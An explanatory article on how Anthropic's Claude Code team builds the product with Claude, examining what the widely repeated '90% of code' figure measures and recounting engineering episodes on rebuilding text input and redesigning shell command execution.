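# How the Claude Code team builds Claude Code with Claude: the 90% figure and the case for faster feedback

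## The talk, its date and the terms it uses

Claude Code is a program that lets Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, write and run software on a user's computer. The engineers who build Claude Code also use it in that work. One of them, Adam Wolff, told a conference audience on 18 November 2025 that 90% of the code his team ships is "written by or with Claude", which doesn't specify how much of it Claude wrote. He gave the figure early in a talk called *Engineering at AI Speed* (2025) and spent the rest of the talk discussing what slows a software team down if writing code no longer does.

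The date of the talk matters because people have repeated the 90% figure without it. Wolff spoke in November 2025 at QCon San Francisco, a three-day conference for senior engineers, architects and team leads. QCon San Francisco's *Speaker* page lists his fifty-minute talk at 10:35 on a Tuesday morning. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, published the recording and a transcript almost six months later, on 7 May 2026. Its page shows that date next to the label "Recorded at", so it looks as if he spoke in May. Anyone who came across the 90% figure in the summer of 2026 was seeing a number from the previous November. Anthropic put a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, into the product six days after the talk, and has added several more since. The published figure has barely changed, though. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), from October, still reports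 that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code.

Wolff came to Anthropic from Robinhood, the share-trading app, where he was head of engineering. Before that he ran the group at Facebook responsible for React and GraphQL, two open source tools that many websites and apps rely on. He does not manage anyone at Anthropic. In an interview for the conference, he said he spent most of his day on the part of Claude Code that runs commands, the build and release process, and the installer and updater. He had written much of the code he discussed in the talk.

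Wolff was also describing his own team's product, which his employer sells, and he told the audience that he was proud of it. The 90% figure is the team's own calculation. To his credit, he included a failure that he put down partly to his own poor homework. The abstract promised a lesson in deliberately simple design, but on stage he said that he had gone back through the team's code to prepare and found stories that were "anything but simple".

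### What Claude Code is

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025 and opened it to everyone on 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), so the product was just under nine months old when Wolff spoke. It began as a program for the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and now also runs in code editors, a desktop app and a browser.

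A language model on its own can only produce text. Claude Code gives the model tools, such as reading a file, editing it, searching a project or running a command, and feeds each result back to the model. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work through a programming task over many steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for everything around the model: the tools, and the management of what information the model receives at each step.

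Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows one small job from start to finish. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. (A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result.) Claude Code sends the request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model first replies with an instruction to run the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests two files, auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. After receiving them, it sends an edit to auth.ts and an instruction to run the tests again. All three now pass, and the model reports the fix. Because that reply doesn't request a tool, the loop ends. The job took four passes through the loop, which Anthropic calls turns.

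Many jobs go less smoothly. If one of the tests had still failed, the error message would have gone back to the model and prompted another edit and another test run. This would have repeated until the model stopped calling tools or the job hit a cap on turns or spending. A larger request, such as restructuring the login code and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls. The developer can also press Escape to halt the work, or type a correction, which the model receives before its next step. The same loop would run on a file without tests, but a wrong edit might produce no error message, and a user could be the first person to notice.

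How closely people supervise the loop has changed since the early days. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before each file edit and each command. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the developer and blogger Simon Willison that in the first months she read every prompt very carefully and often refused permission (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in an automatic mode, in which a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones.

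### One change, from idea to user report

Engineers call the path from an idea to a working product the software development lifecycle (SDLC). Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* divides it into six stages: planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. As a very small example, on 21 November 2025, three days after the talk, the team released a version of Claude Code that lets users press Ctrl-Y to paste back text they have just deleted. Claude Code's source is closed, as AR (2026) points out in *Claude Code Release Pulse*, so outsiders see the release but not the work behind it. The steps between the idea and the release are the ones that most software teams follow.

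First, somebody has to want the key and decide what it should do. Older terminal programs have had it for decades, so designing it mostly meant copying them. The next step is implementation, which means writing the code for the change. It doesn't include deciding on the change, checking it, releasing it or finding out how people use it. A coding agent does most of its work during implementation. The developer describes the behaviour, and the agent edits the files and runs the tests, much as it did with auth.ts.

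Before new code goes into the product, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Colleagues can see which lines changed and comment on each one. Each pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automated builds and tests. Many teams make review and CI mandatory. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes rules that disable the merge button until another collaborator has approved the change and CI has passed. Merging adds the change to the main code, and reverting removes it.

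Merged code becomes production code once it is in the version that users run. Even then, a team can hold back a feature with a feature flag, a switch that turns the feature on or off without a new release. Claude Code fetches the settings for its feature flags over the network. A version from November 2026 lets users turn off this fetching, and each flag then uses its built-in value.

Anthropic's staff get new features before anyone else. Using one's own product in daily work is called dogfooding, and Willison learned that people inside Anthropic call it "ant fooding". By July 2026 the practice had become a condition of release. Wu told him that a feature must reach a set number of active users inside the company, and keep enough of them, before the team offers it to the public.

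The Claude Code team can use a test to check whether Ctrl-Y pastes the right text. It needs evals to tell whether a new sentence in the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model has made the product better or worse, which is much harder because the same request can produce different work on each run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an eval as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output, usually over several attempts. At first the team had no evals and relied on the reactions of staff and users. It later added evals for narrow matters, such as whether answers were concise, and then for harder ones, such as whether Claude was building more than the job required.

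Bug reports follow a release. Ctrl-Y had a bug that pasted lines back in the wrong order if a user had deleted several in a row. Anthropic lists the fix in its changelog, the public record of what changes in each version, just after the entry for 16 December. A feedback loop is the full cycle of making a change, releasing it, seeing what happens and deciding what to do next. For this minor shortcut, the loop took more than three weeks.

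The team can remove a feature soon after releasing it. On Saturday 6 December 2025 it released a feature that let several terminals connect to the VS Code editor at once. The next day it released another version whose only listed change was to revert that feature, which had made the software slow to respond. Three days later the changelog recorded the team "unshipping" two of Claude's tools, meaning removing them after users already had them, and replacing them with a single new one. The team had also marked a feature called output styles for retirement on 30 October, but reprieved it on 4 November after users complained.

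### How often the team releases

Wolff described two rhythms. Inside Anthropic the team releases continuously. For everyone else it tries to put out a new version every weekday.

Two months earlier, Gergely Orosz (2025), who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, reported in *How Claude Code is built* that every change an engineer made went out to Anthropic staff as a new package, at a rate of 60 to 100 packages a day. The team then had around a dozen engineers, each opening about five pull requests a day, where one or two would be normal at most technology companies. Twelve engineers at that rate would open 60 pull requests a day, which is consistent with the low end of the package count.

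The pace of public releases is easier to check, and the team meets its "daily" aim a little more than half the time. The changelog for November 2025 lists 18 versions, two of them on the day of the talk, spread over 11 of the month's 20 weekdays and one Saturday. Some version numbers are skipped, so a few releases may have gone unlisted. AR went through the same changelog from April 2025 to early September 2026 and found 385 versions on 258 days. Of those days, 33 were at weekends, which leaves 225 of about 370 weekdays, or three in five. Anthropic has kept up the habit, listing new versions on six of the eight weekdays between 30 October and 10 November 2026.

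AR also found that the number of versions per month has hardly changed, while the number of changelog entries per month rose from 56 in April 2025 to 735 in August 2026. Some of the increase may come from more diligent note-taking, and April is an unreliable baseline because 17 of its 27 versions are dated to the day the changelog began. But note-taking alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise, which suggests that each release now contains far more changes.

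Wolff stressed that the constant releasing was the point of his talk. Drawing on three episodes in the product's history, he argued that implementation used to be the bottleneck in software work, the stage that limits the pace of the whole, and that coding agents have ended this. He said a team is now limited by how quickly it can release a change to users and learn from what they do with it.

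## What the 90% figure counts

Wolff said that the team calculates the 90% figure, so it is more than an impression, and that it covers code shipped to production, which excludes scripts and experiments that never reach users. He didn't describe the calculation, and the phrase "written by or with Claude" could cover very different amounts of work by Claude. An engineer might write a function by hand and have Claude fix one failing test. Claude might draft a file that the engineer then mostly rewrites. Or the engineer might decide what a change should do and leave all the writing to Claude. Under a generous definition, the code in all three cases would count toward the figure.

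Most work with Claude Code probably looks like the last of these. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The study looked at users in general rather than Wolff's colleagues, but it suggests that Claude can write every line of code and still be following someone else's plan.

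The percentage depends on whether the team counts lines of code, pull requests, or commits, which are the saved batches of changes inside a pull request. It also depends on whether Claude gets credit for anything it helped write or only for what it wrote alone. Wolff's "or with" suggests the figure includes anything Claude helped write, but he gave no indication of the unit.

### One month of code, counted six ways

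The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month, containing 400 commits and 20,000 lines.

Claude wrote 40 of the 100 pull requests alone, with 100 commits and 14,000 lines in total. Engineers wrote another 10 without Claude, with 50 commits and 1,000 lines. Engineers and Claude shared the remaining 50, which had 250 commits and 5,000 lines. Of those shared commits, Claude made 100 alone, the engineers made 50 alone, and they made 100 together. Claude wrote 3,000 of the shared lines and the engineers wrote 2,000.

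| Unit | Credit for any involvement | Credit for sole authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 90% | 40% |
| Commits | 75% | 50% |
| Lines | 95% | 85% |

For lines, the looser rule counts every line in any pull request Claude worked on (19,000), and the stricter one counts only the lines Claude wrote itself (17,000). Both counts are high because Claude's solo pull requests average 350 lines and the shared ones only 100. The team could accurately report either 90% or 40%, depending on what it counts.

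Claude's share also depends on which lines are left out. If Claude also wrote 30,000 lines of scripts that somebody ran once and threw away, counting them raises its share from 85% to 94%. If a build tool rather than a person produced 1,000 of the lines not credited to Claude, excluding those raises the share from 85% to 89%, even though nobody's work changed.

Anthropic's real figures have varied in the same way. In October 2025, a month before Wolff's talk, the AI safety research group Redwood Research published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines merged across the company. Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that ran once. These were outsiders' estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, and Redwood warned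 that the broader share was hard to measure. Redwood also believed that a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached about 90% of merged lines. It didn't name them, but the Claude Code team is an obvious candidate, so Wolff's number is believable even if it counts only merged lines.

### The published figures side by side

Public figures for Claude's share of the Claude Code codebase go back to mid-2025. Boris Cherny, who created the product and heads its team, put it at "probably near 80%" in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, guessed "95-plus" on another podcast that June, which seems to be the earliest public figure of 90% or more. Both men were estimating. Wolff's 90% came five months later, and his verb suggests that it came from an actual count.

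Cherny has also given separate figures for his own code. Claude Code wrote about 10% of it at first, according to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026). In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the share had reached 100% and that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. In a post quoted in snowan's *Boris Cherny*, he said he had merged 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, "each one 100% written by Claude". That count meets the strictest rule in the worked example, which requires Claude to be the sole author of a whole pull request. These figures cover only Cherny, who runs the team that makes Claude Code.

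The best-documented figure covers the whole company. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on how far AI is speeding up its own development, states that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. According to a footnote, the figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no human typed. The same footnote says the "90% or more" cited by the company's leaders includes scripts and experimental code.

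Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese financial news site. The number comes from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files with the US markets regulator before selling shares to the public. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in an S-1, so this is a stronger source than a remark on a podcast. But the brief doesn't define "contributions". This figure can be compared with the earlier one only if it counts lines merged to production, in which case Claude's share rose by several points over the summer.

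One of the lower figures, 65%, describes the most independent work. In July 2026 Cat Wu told Willison that Claude Tag was landing 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside Slack, the workplace chat app. A team can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request to fix each one. When an engineer has Claude Code write a whole feature, that work counts toward the other 35%. The 65% measures Claude Tag's share of the pull requests, so it doesn't show a drop from 90%.

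The most recent figure for Claude Code is from 16 November 2026, about a year after the talk. Osmani (2026) wrote in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that about 90% of the team's code is "written and reviewed by Claude".

| Date | Share | What it counts | Whose code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | near 80% | not stated | Claude Code | Latent Space |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines | all of Anthropic | Redwood Research |
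| November 2025 | 90% | production code "by or with" Claude, unit not stated | Claude Code | Wolff |
| January 2026 | 100% | pull requests | Cherny only | Nolan |
| May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged to production | all of Anthropic | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | 65% | pull requests landed by Claude Tag | product engineering team | Willison |
| September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions", not defined | all of Anthropic | 金融界 |
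| November 2026 | about 90% | code "written and reviewed" by Claude | Claude Code | Osmani |

People who repeat these numbers often attach them to the wrong group. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, introduced an interview with Wu by saying that Claude Code now writes 90% of Anthropic's code, although the figure covers only one product. The Decoder, an AI news site, gave the share as over 90% in its headline about the June report, but its article correctly said more than 80%. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), about the S-1, credits Claude in its headline with writing 90% of "Claude's code", which could mean code for the model, the product or the company.

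### A year at 90%

The share hardly moved between the two Novembers, but the work changed a great deal. In the summer before Wolff's talk, each engineer on the team was opening about five pull requests a day. In June 2026, Cherny told a conference that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*. Cherny added that in most Claude Code sessions, the prompts now came from another Claude. On many mornings he woke to find pull requests that Claude had thought of and tested without him. The change went well beyond his team. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

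A share can't reflect much of this once it nears 100%. A team at 90% can gain only ten more points, however much its tools improve. The share can also stay the same while the amount of code grows. If Claude wrote 9,000 of a team's 10,000 lines one month and 90,000 of 100,000 a year later (invented numbers again), the share would be 90% both times. The other 10% could grow tenfold even as people typed less, because some of those lines may be auto-generated, as they are in Anthropic's company-wide count, and auto-generated code tends to grow along with everything else.

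Wolff's figure included code written *with* Claude, while Osmani's covers code that Claude both wrote and reviewed, which sounds like a much higher bar. If both men chose their words carefully, the same 90% now describes a far larger role for Claude, but they may not have. In June, Cherny said on stage that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". The team is unlikely to have gone back to writing a tenth of its code by hand by November, so either at least one of these numbers is probably imprecise or they count different things.

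Even an exact share wouldn't show how much time the engineers saved. An engineer might write the same 100 lines a day as before while Claude adds 900 lines of extras that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude's share would be 90%, but the engineer would have saved no time. If Claude instead wrote 90 of the engineer's usual 100 lines, its share would also be 90%, but the engineer would have far less to type. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of little value.

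One reader replied under the post that this was hard to believe of merged code. The reader argued that developers at good companies are still responsible for what they put in a pull request, so a gain of less than about four times would be surprising. Neither side had measurements from Anthropic. Redwood did point out that people who use AI as much as they can, to learn its limits or to test their own product, will raise the share without gaining much speed. This applies in particular to Wolff's Claude Code team, which uses AI this way for both reasons.

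The share of code written by Claude was more informative while it was rising. Its increase at Anthropic from low single digits to more than 80% in fifteen months shows that the company's engineers changed how they worked. Since then, other measures have had more room to change. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that in September 2026 Anthropic put the part of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%. According to the S-1, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code that month.

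### Amodei's forecast

The 90% figure attracts so much attention partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted it. In a March 2025 interview, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they were building and make the overall design decisions. Redwood Research pointed out that people often drop the "may" when they quote his twelve-month prediction.

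The six months ended in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei answered, "not uniformly."

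Redwood concluded that the forecast had failed. Even when it read the forecast in Amodei's favour, as covering only Anthropic and not the whole profession, it found a company-wide share of merged lines nearer 50%. It didn't blame the journalists who reported the 90% as fact, since Amodei had said it and only partly retracted it. Redwood argued that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and should publish the share in an official document and explain how it was measured. The June 2026 report, with its footnote on units and gaps, does much of this.

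In January 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) said the forecast had become "an operational reality". In an interview published seven weeks later, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny put the average across Anthropic at something like 80%. Amodei's twelve months ended at about that time, when AI was writing essentially all of Cherny's own code but not essentially all of the company's.

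Redwood expected a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction to come true nine to fifteen months after he made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's count for May 2026, month fourteen, was over 80%. The first official company-wide figure above 90% is for September 2026, month eighteen. On these figures, Amodei's prediction came true at Anthropic about a year late, and Redwood's estimate was also slightly too optimistic. However, Anthropic's attribution has gaps, so the true share could have passed 90% before the summer.

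The 90% forecast was much less accurate for everybody's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, put Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub at 4.5%, or 2.6 million a week. That figure excludes other companies' agents and the code that businesses keep private, so the share for all AI must have been higher, but it would have had to be twenty times higher to reach 90%.

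## Case one: rebuilding the text input

The first of the three episodes is about the box where users type their requests to Claude. Many terminal programs leave this part to Readline, a decades-old library that lets users type and edit a line and normally passes it to the program when they press Enter. Wolff showed some of Readline's many shortcuts on stage with a very short program. Ctrl-A jumps to the start of the line, Ctrl-E jumps to the end, and Ctrl-K cuts text that Ctrl-Y can paste back. The conventional advice is against dropping Readline, which would require a team to write all of this again.

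The Claude Code team dropped it because the program has to react before the user presses Enter. A slash opens a menu of commands. An @ starts a search for file names on the user's disk, and Tab completes the name. To do any of this, Claude Code has to intercept and interpret every keystroke. Wolff said the team knew this from the start. He didn't think they had a real choice, since the program would mostly take user input.

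### A cursor that never changes

Wolff wrote the replacement about two months before the first public release, as one of his first contributions to the product. It was a class, a unit of code that bundles data with the operations on it, and was about 300 lines long. It tracked the text and the cursor's position. It also handled word wrapping, which is harder than it sounds because the next character alone doesn't show whether a word will fit on the line. The program sometimes has to go back and move the whole word down.

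Cursors were immutable, meaning that each operation produced a new cursor and left the old one unchanged. For example, suppose the cursor is at the end of the word "cat", written cat|. Moving left twice and typing an h produces three new cursors, ca|t, c|at and ch|at, and leaves the original as cat|.

This makes the class easy to test. An engineer writes the starting text, the keys and the expected result, ch|at, and the computer checks whether the class produces it. The test doesn't need a terminal or a person at a keyboard, and earlier tests can't affect it. Wolff thought this was the most important thing about the class. It also suits a coding agent's loop of edits and tests, since a result of c|hat instead of ch|at shows what needs fixing.

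### Vim mode in one pull request

Vim is a text editor in which ordinary letters double as commands. The j key types a j in one mode and moves the cursor down a line in another. Wolff, a self-described diehard Vim user, was delighted when a friend on the team added Vim keys to Claude Code in one pull request, around the time of the first public release. The new code was probably longer than the original class, and it came with a huge number of tests. Wolff said the tests made the job possible, and that it went fast because Claude could run them and then adjust the code.

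The immutable design probably helped too. In Vim, pressing d and then a movement key deletes everything between the cursor and the place where that key would have moved it. The program needs both positions at once, and it has them because creating the new cursor leaves the old one unchanged.

That pull request added only part of Vim. Anthropic's changelog lists word movement as added on 8 May 2025 and the c command, which replaces text, on 10 July. Copying and pasting with Vim's own keys arrived on 7 January 2026. According to Anthropic's current guide, users still can't select a rectangular block of text. Wolff's friend shipped a usable first version very quickly, and the team spent most of a year adding missing features.

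### Three ways to count the same text

About two months after the release, more people outside the English-speaking world began to use Claude Code. Wolff told the audience that he then learned Unicode was the reason everyone had told him not to rebuild text input.

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to each letter and symbol. In plain English text, one code point is one character and fills one column of the terminal. In other text, the numbers of code points, characters and columns can all differ. For example, the string ñ日本語🧑‍🌾 contains a Spanish letter, the Japanese word for the Japanese language and a farmer emoji. Suppose the computer has stored the ñ as a plain n followed by a separate tilde, which Unicode allows. The farmer consists of three code points: a person, an invisible joining character and a sheaf of rice.

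| Part of the string | Code points | Characters the user sees | Screen columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ñ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 日本語 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 🧑‍🌾 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole string | 8 | 5 | 9 |

If the cursor moves by code point, crossing these five characters takes eight presses of the right arrow, and three of those presses leave the cursor inside a character. Pressing Backspace at the end might delete only the rice from the farmer emoji, leaving a plain person emoji.

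Cursor movement depends on the middle count. The Unicode Consortium (2025) uses the term "grapheme cluster" for its best approximation of what a user thinks of as one character, and publishes rules for finding where each cluster ends. The eight code points in the example have seven gaps between them. One rule forbids a break before an accent mark or a joining character, so the tilde stays with the n and the joiner stays with the person. Another forbids a break between the joiner and the second emoji, which attaches the rice. No special rule covers the other four gaps, so each is a boundary, and together they divide the string into the five clusters shown in the table.

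The column count comes from a separate part of the standard, where the Unicode Consortium (2026) classes Japanese characters like these, and most emoji, as wide. A terminal normally gives a wide character two columns. The tilde takes no space of its own, so the total is 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. A program that adds the widths one code point at a time would get 11, because it counts the person and the rice separately. Hashimoto, who develops a terminal program, wrote that most terminal software works this way and that it causes many errors.

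Even 9 isn't always correct, because some terminals can't draw the combined farmer and instead show a person next to some rice, in which case 11 is correct. The Unicode Consortium warns that its width categories aren't an off-the-shelf solution for terminals. Quast, who tests terminals for Unicode support, also describes an invisible character that can turn certain one-column emoji into two-column ones.

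The team changed the class to work in grapheme clusters and added thorough tests. Wolff called this complicated but "not so bad", and said it went in pretty quickly. But the first entry in Anthropic's changelog about cursor movement in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text is dated 24 June 2025, four months after the first release.

### The End key

Then somebody reported that pressing the End key didn't take the cursor to the end of the line. This happened because an accented letter can be stored in more than one way. An ñ can be a single code point or, as in the example, an n followed by a tilde. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) defines the two as equivalent, so they should look and behave the same, but they have different lengths.

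Wolff didn't explain exactly how this broke the End key, but a mismatch in code point counts could have caused it. The word "mañana" has six code points if the ñ is stored as one and seven if it is stored as two. If one part of the program calculates that the line ends after six code points, but another part holds the seven-code-point version, the cursor will stop just before the last a.

The team fixed this by converting all the text to one form, called NFC, which uses a single code point wherever Unicode has one. In NFC the example string has seven code points rather than eight. It still has five grapheme clusters and nine columns, and the farmer emoji still takes three code points, so the program also needs to count in clusters. According to the Unicode Consortium, cluster boundaries fall in the same places in either form. A class that counted only in clusters should therefore have found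 the end of the line even without the conversion, which suggests that some of the code was still counting in smaller units.

Even after converting the text, the program has to check the join whenever new text arrives. If the box contains an n and the user pastes in a lone tilde mark, each piece is valid NFC but the combination isn't. This may be why Wolff described the fix, for which he called Claude Code "a superstar", as a major refactor, a reorganisation of existing code. It moved many functions inside a new class, hiding their details from the rest of the program, and added a few hundred lines and a lot more tests.

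The rebuild was a good job for Claude because the correct behaviour was already written down. Unicode's rules are public and precise, and the Unicode Consortium supplies a file of test cases for normalisation. But this also weakens Wolff's claim that the team had to ship the product to find out what it needed. Anyone who had read the rules beforehand could have predicted both faults. The team instead learned about them from its users, and those who wrote in English would hardly have noticed them.

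### Slow typing

Meanwhile, Claude Code was doing more and more work in the background, and typing was getting slower. Wolff and his colleagues looked at the cursor class again and found that every new cursor worked out the layout of the entire text as soon as the program created it. Pressing the left arrow doesn't change where any line wraps, but the class rewrapped every line anyway.

With the immutable design, this took a lot of computation, since every operation creates a new cursor. In the "cat" example, the program makes four cursors, so it would lay out the text four times even if it displayed only the last one. The fix was to delay each cursor's layout until the program needs to draw it. If the program draws only ch|at, it now calculates one layout instead of four.

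The friend who had built Vim mode also did this work, in about a day. He told Wolff that he "got nerd sniped hard", slang for being unable to leave an interesting problem alone. This time he had a benchmark to measure speed as well as the tests. With only one of these, an agent could write slow code that passes the tests or fast code that doesn't work. Wolff said the work went really fast with both.

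He gave no timings, so it's hard to know how much difference it made for users. Anthropic's changelog lists two fixes for typing lag on 19 September 2025, one of them for lag that was "especially noticeable with large prompts". That would fit with wrapping the whole text on every key press, though the changelog doesn't give the cause. In January 2026, a change to the code that draws the screen improved typing speed again.

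### What counts as a win

Wolff called the episode "a huge win". The team had done something it wasn't supposed to do, shipped a bunch of bugs, fixed them fast and ended up with total control over the input. He credited the architecture. The class depended on no outside code, so Claude and the engineers could "rip through" changes even when the details became complicated.

The tests made the repairs quick, because Claude could rewrite large parts of the class and know within moments whether it had broken anything that used to work. They hadn't revealed the Unicode faults or the slow typing, because nobody had thought to test for them. In the next episode, the whole design was wrong, and the team had to throw its tests away.

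Tests also can't catch a change that works as the team intended but that users dislike. On 7 July 2025 the team made Ctrl-U the key for undo. Readline users expect Ctrl-U to delete back to the start of the line, and three days later the team moved undo to another key. In April 2026 the team made Ctrl-U clear the whole input box, then reversed the change the next day, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026).

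These reversals support Wolff's claim that the team fixes things fast, but the work of replacing Readline has gone on much longer than the talk suggests. Just after the talk, the team added Ctrl-Y, one of the Readline shortcuts he had demonstrated on stage. In December 2025 Anthropic fixed a fault that made the cursor jump over a run of Chinese text as if it were one word, and in February 2026 it fixed vowels in Thai and Lao. The April release that restored Ctrl-U also made Ctrl-A and Ctrl-E match Readline in multi-line text, and corrected a message that overcounted emoji. Later in 2026, more than a year after dropping Readline, the team switched the shortcuts for moving by word to Readline's conventions as well.

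The decision could still have been right, since Readline alone wouldn't have given the team the control it wanted over slash commands and file mentions, and most of the later faults were small. But the usual advice against rebuilding text input is mainly a warning that it will need repairs for a long time, and it did. The team's answer was that, with Claude's help, each repair now took little enough work to be acceptable.

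Wolff didn't say which lines Claude wrote. By his account, it mainly helped with the coding by extending the class, reorganising it for NFC, and running the tests and adjusting the code until they passed. People decided to replace Readline, and Wolff presented the design of the class as his own work. His friend took on Vim mode and the speed problem, and users found the End key bug. When an audience member asked how he divides the work in general, Wolff said he usually starts by asking Claude to brainstorm. He normally has an idea in mind already and steers the conversation towards it.

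## Case two: running shell commands

Claude Code controls the user's computer mainly through a shell, a program that takes typed commands and runs them. If someone types `git status`, the shell finds the git program, starts it and shows what it prints. Claude Code works with Bash and Zsh, two of the most common shells, although the team named its tool for running commands after Bash.

Both test runs in the auth.ts example were shell commands. Claude also needs the shell to install a package, start a server or open a pull request, and Claude Code has come to depend on it more. *BashTool*, an outside analysis of an early version, reproduces instructions that told the model not to search files through the shell, because it had separate tools for that. On Macs and Linux, Anthropic now leaves those tools out by default and Claude searches with shell commands instead, so a slow shell would delay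 almost every job.

Wolff recalled thinking, "How hard can it be?" when he started work on this part of the product, which he ended up building twice.

### One shell for the whole session

Wolff called his first version the most naive one possible. Claude Code opened a single shell and kept it open, and Claude sent it one command at a time, as a person at a terminal would. Changes one command made to the shell carried over to the next. If Claude ran `cd tests`, for example, the next command ran in the tests folder. Claude could also run `export MODE=debug` to set an environment variable, a named value that other programs can look up, and every later command could read it.

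With a persistent shell like this, it's hard to tell when a command has finished. The shell stays open, so its output never ends, and a pause might only mean that the command is slow. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, still uses a persistent shell and shows one solution. After each command, the developer's program sends a second command that prints a unique marker line. Any output before the marker belongs to the first command.

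This fails if a command waits for input, because the marker never appears and every later command is stuck. An unclosed quotation mark can have the same effect, because the shell treats whatever arrives next as more of the quoted text, including the instruction to print the marker. The guide's remedy is a time limit, after which the program kills the shell and opens a new one, losing the current folder and the variables. Wolff didn't say whether his version used markers. He too found it difficult to keep commands in order and recover from faults, but he got it working.

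### Four commands at once

A model can request several tools in one reply, which Anthropic calls parallel tool use. In early 2025 Claude didn't do this reliably, and Anthropic warned developers that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less likely to do it. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) offers a workaround called a batch tool, which only holds several other tool calls. The developer's program unpacks these calls and runs them together. The Claude Code team built a batch tool too. Wolff said running tools in parallel turned out to be very important for the agent's performance, which the team hadn't really known at the start.

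The persistent shell cancelled the benefit because it ran commands one at a time, even when several arrived together. Suppose Claude requests four commands in one reply (the times are invented).

| Command | Time needed | Finishes at, in one shell | Finishes at, in four shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the changed files | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Search the project | 2 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| Check the code for type errors | 6 s | 9 s | 6 s |
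| Run the tests | 9 s | 18 s | 9 s |

All the results go back to the model in one message, so the model waits 18 seconds with one shell and nine with four. The saving would be smaller if the commands competed for the same processor, and a command that needs another's output has to wait for it. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* says that independent, read-only operations are usually safe to run in parallel, while tools with shared state might be better run in sequence. Even unrelated commands share state in a persistent shell.

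### A fresh shell for each command

Wolff deleted the persistent shell, including a lot of code he had "laboriously crafted", and wrote a version that starts a new shell for every command. The new version was a lot faster, and its code was simpler without the queue. An unclosed quotation mark could now break only the command that contained it.

Getting the output back was harder. Claude Code ran on Node, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Node has a built-in way to start a command inside a shell, but Wolff found that using it made commands take about twice as long to start. He also wanted more control over pipes, the channels that carry output from one program to another. In C or Python, a programmer can create a pipe and connect it later, which helps with recovering from errors, but in Node the pipe has to be ready before the command starts. The team tried "a gazillion" arrangements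 before it found one that worked.

Claude was less help here than with the cursor class, and Wolff said its ideas about what would work in Node tended to be wrong. He gave no examples but pointed out that the shell, unlike the cursor class, was all about dependencies. The shell code has to work with Node, the operating system and whatever the user has installed, so a wrong guess can look right in the code and even work on one machine.

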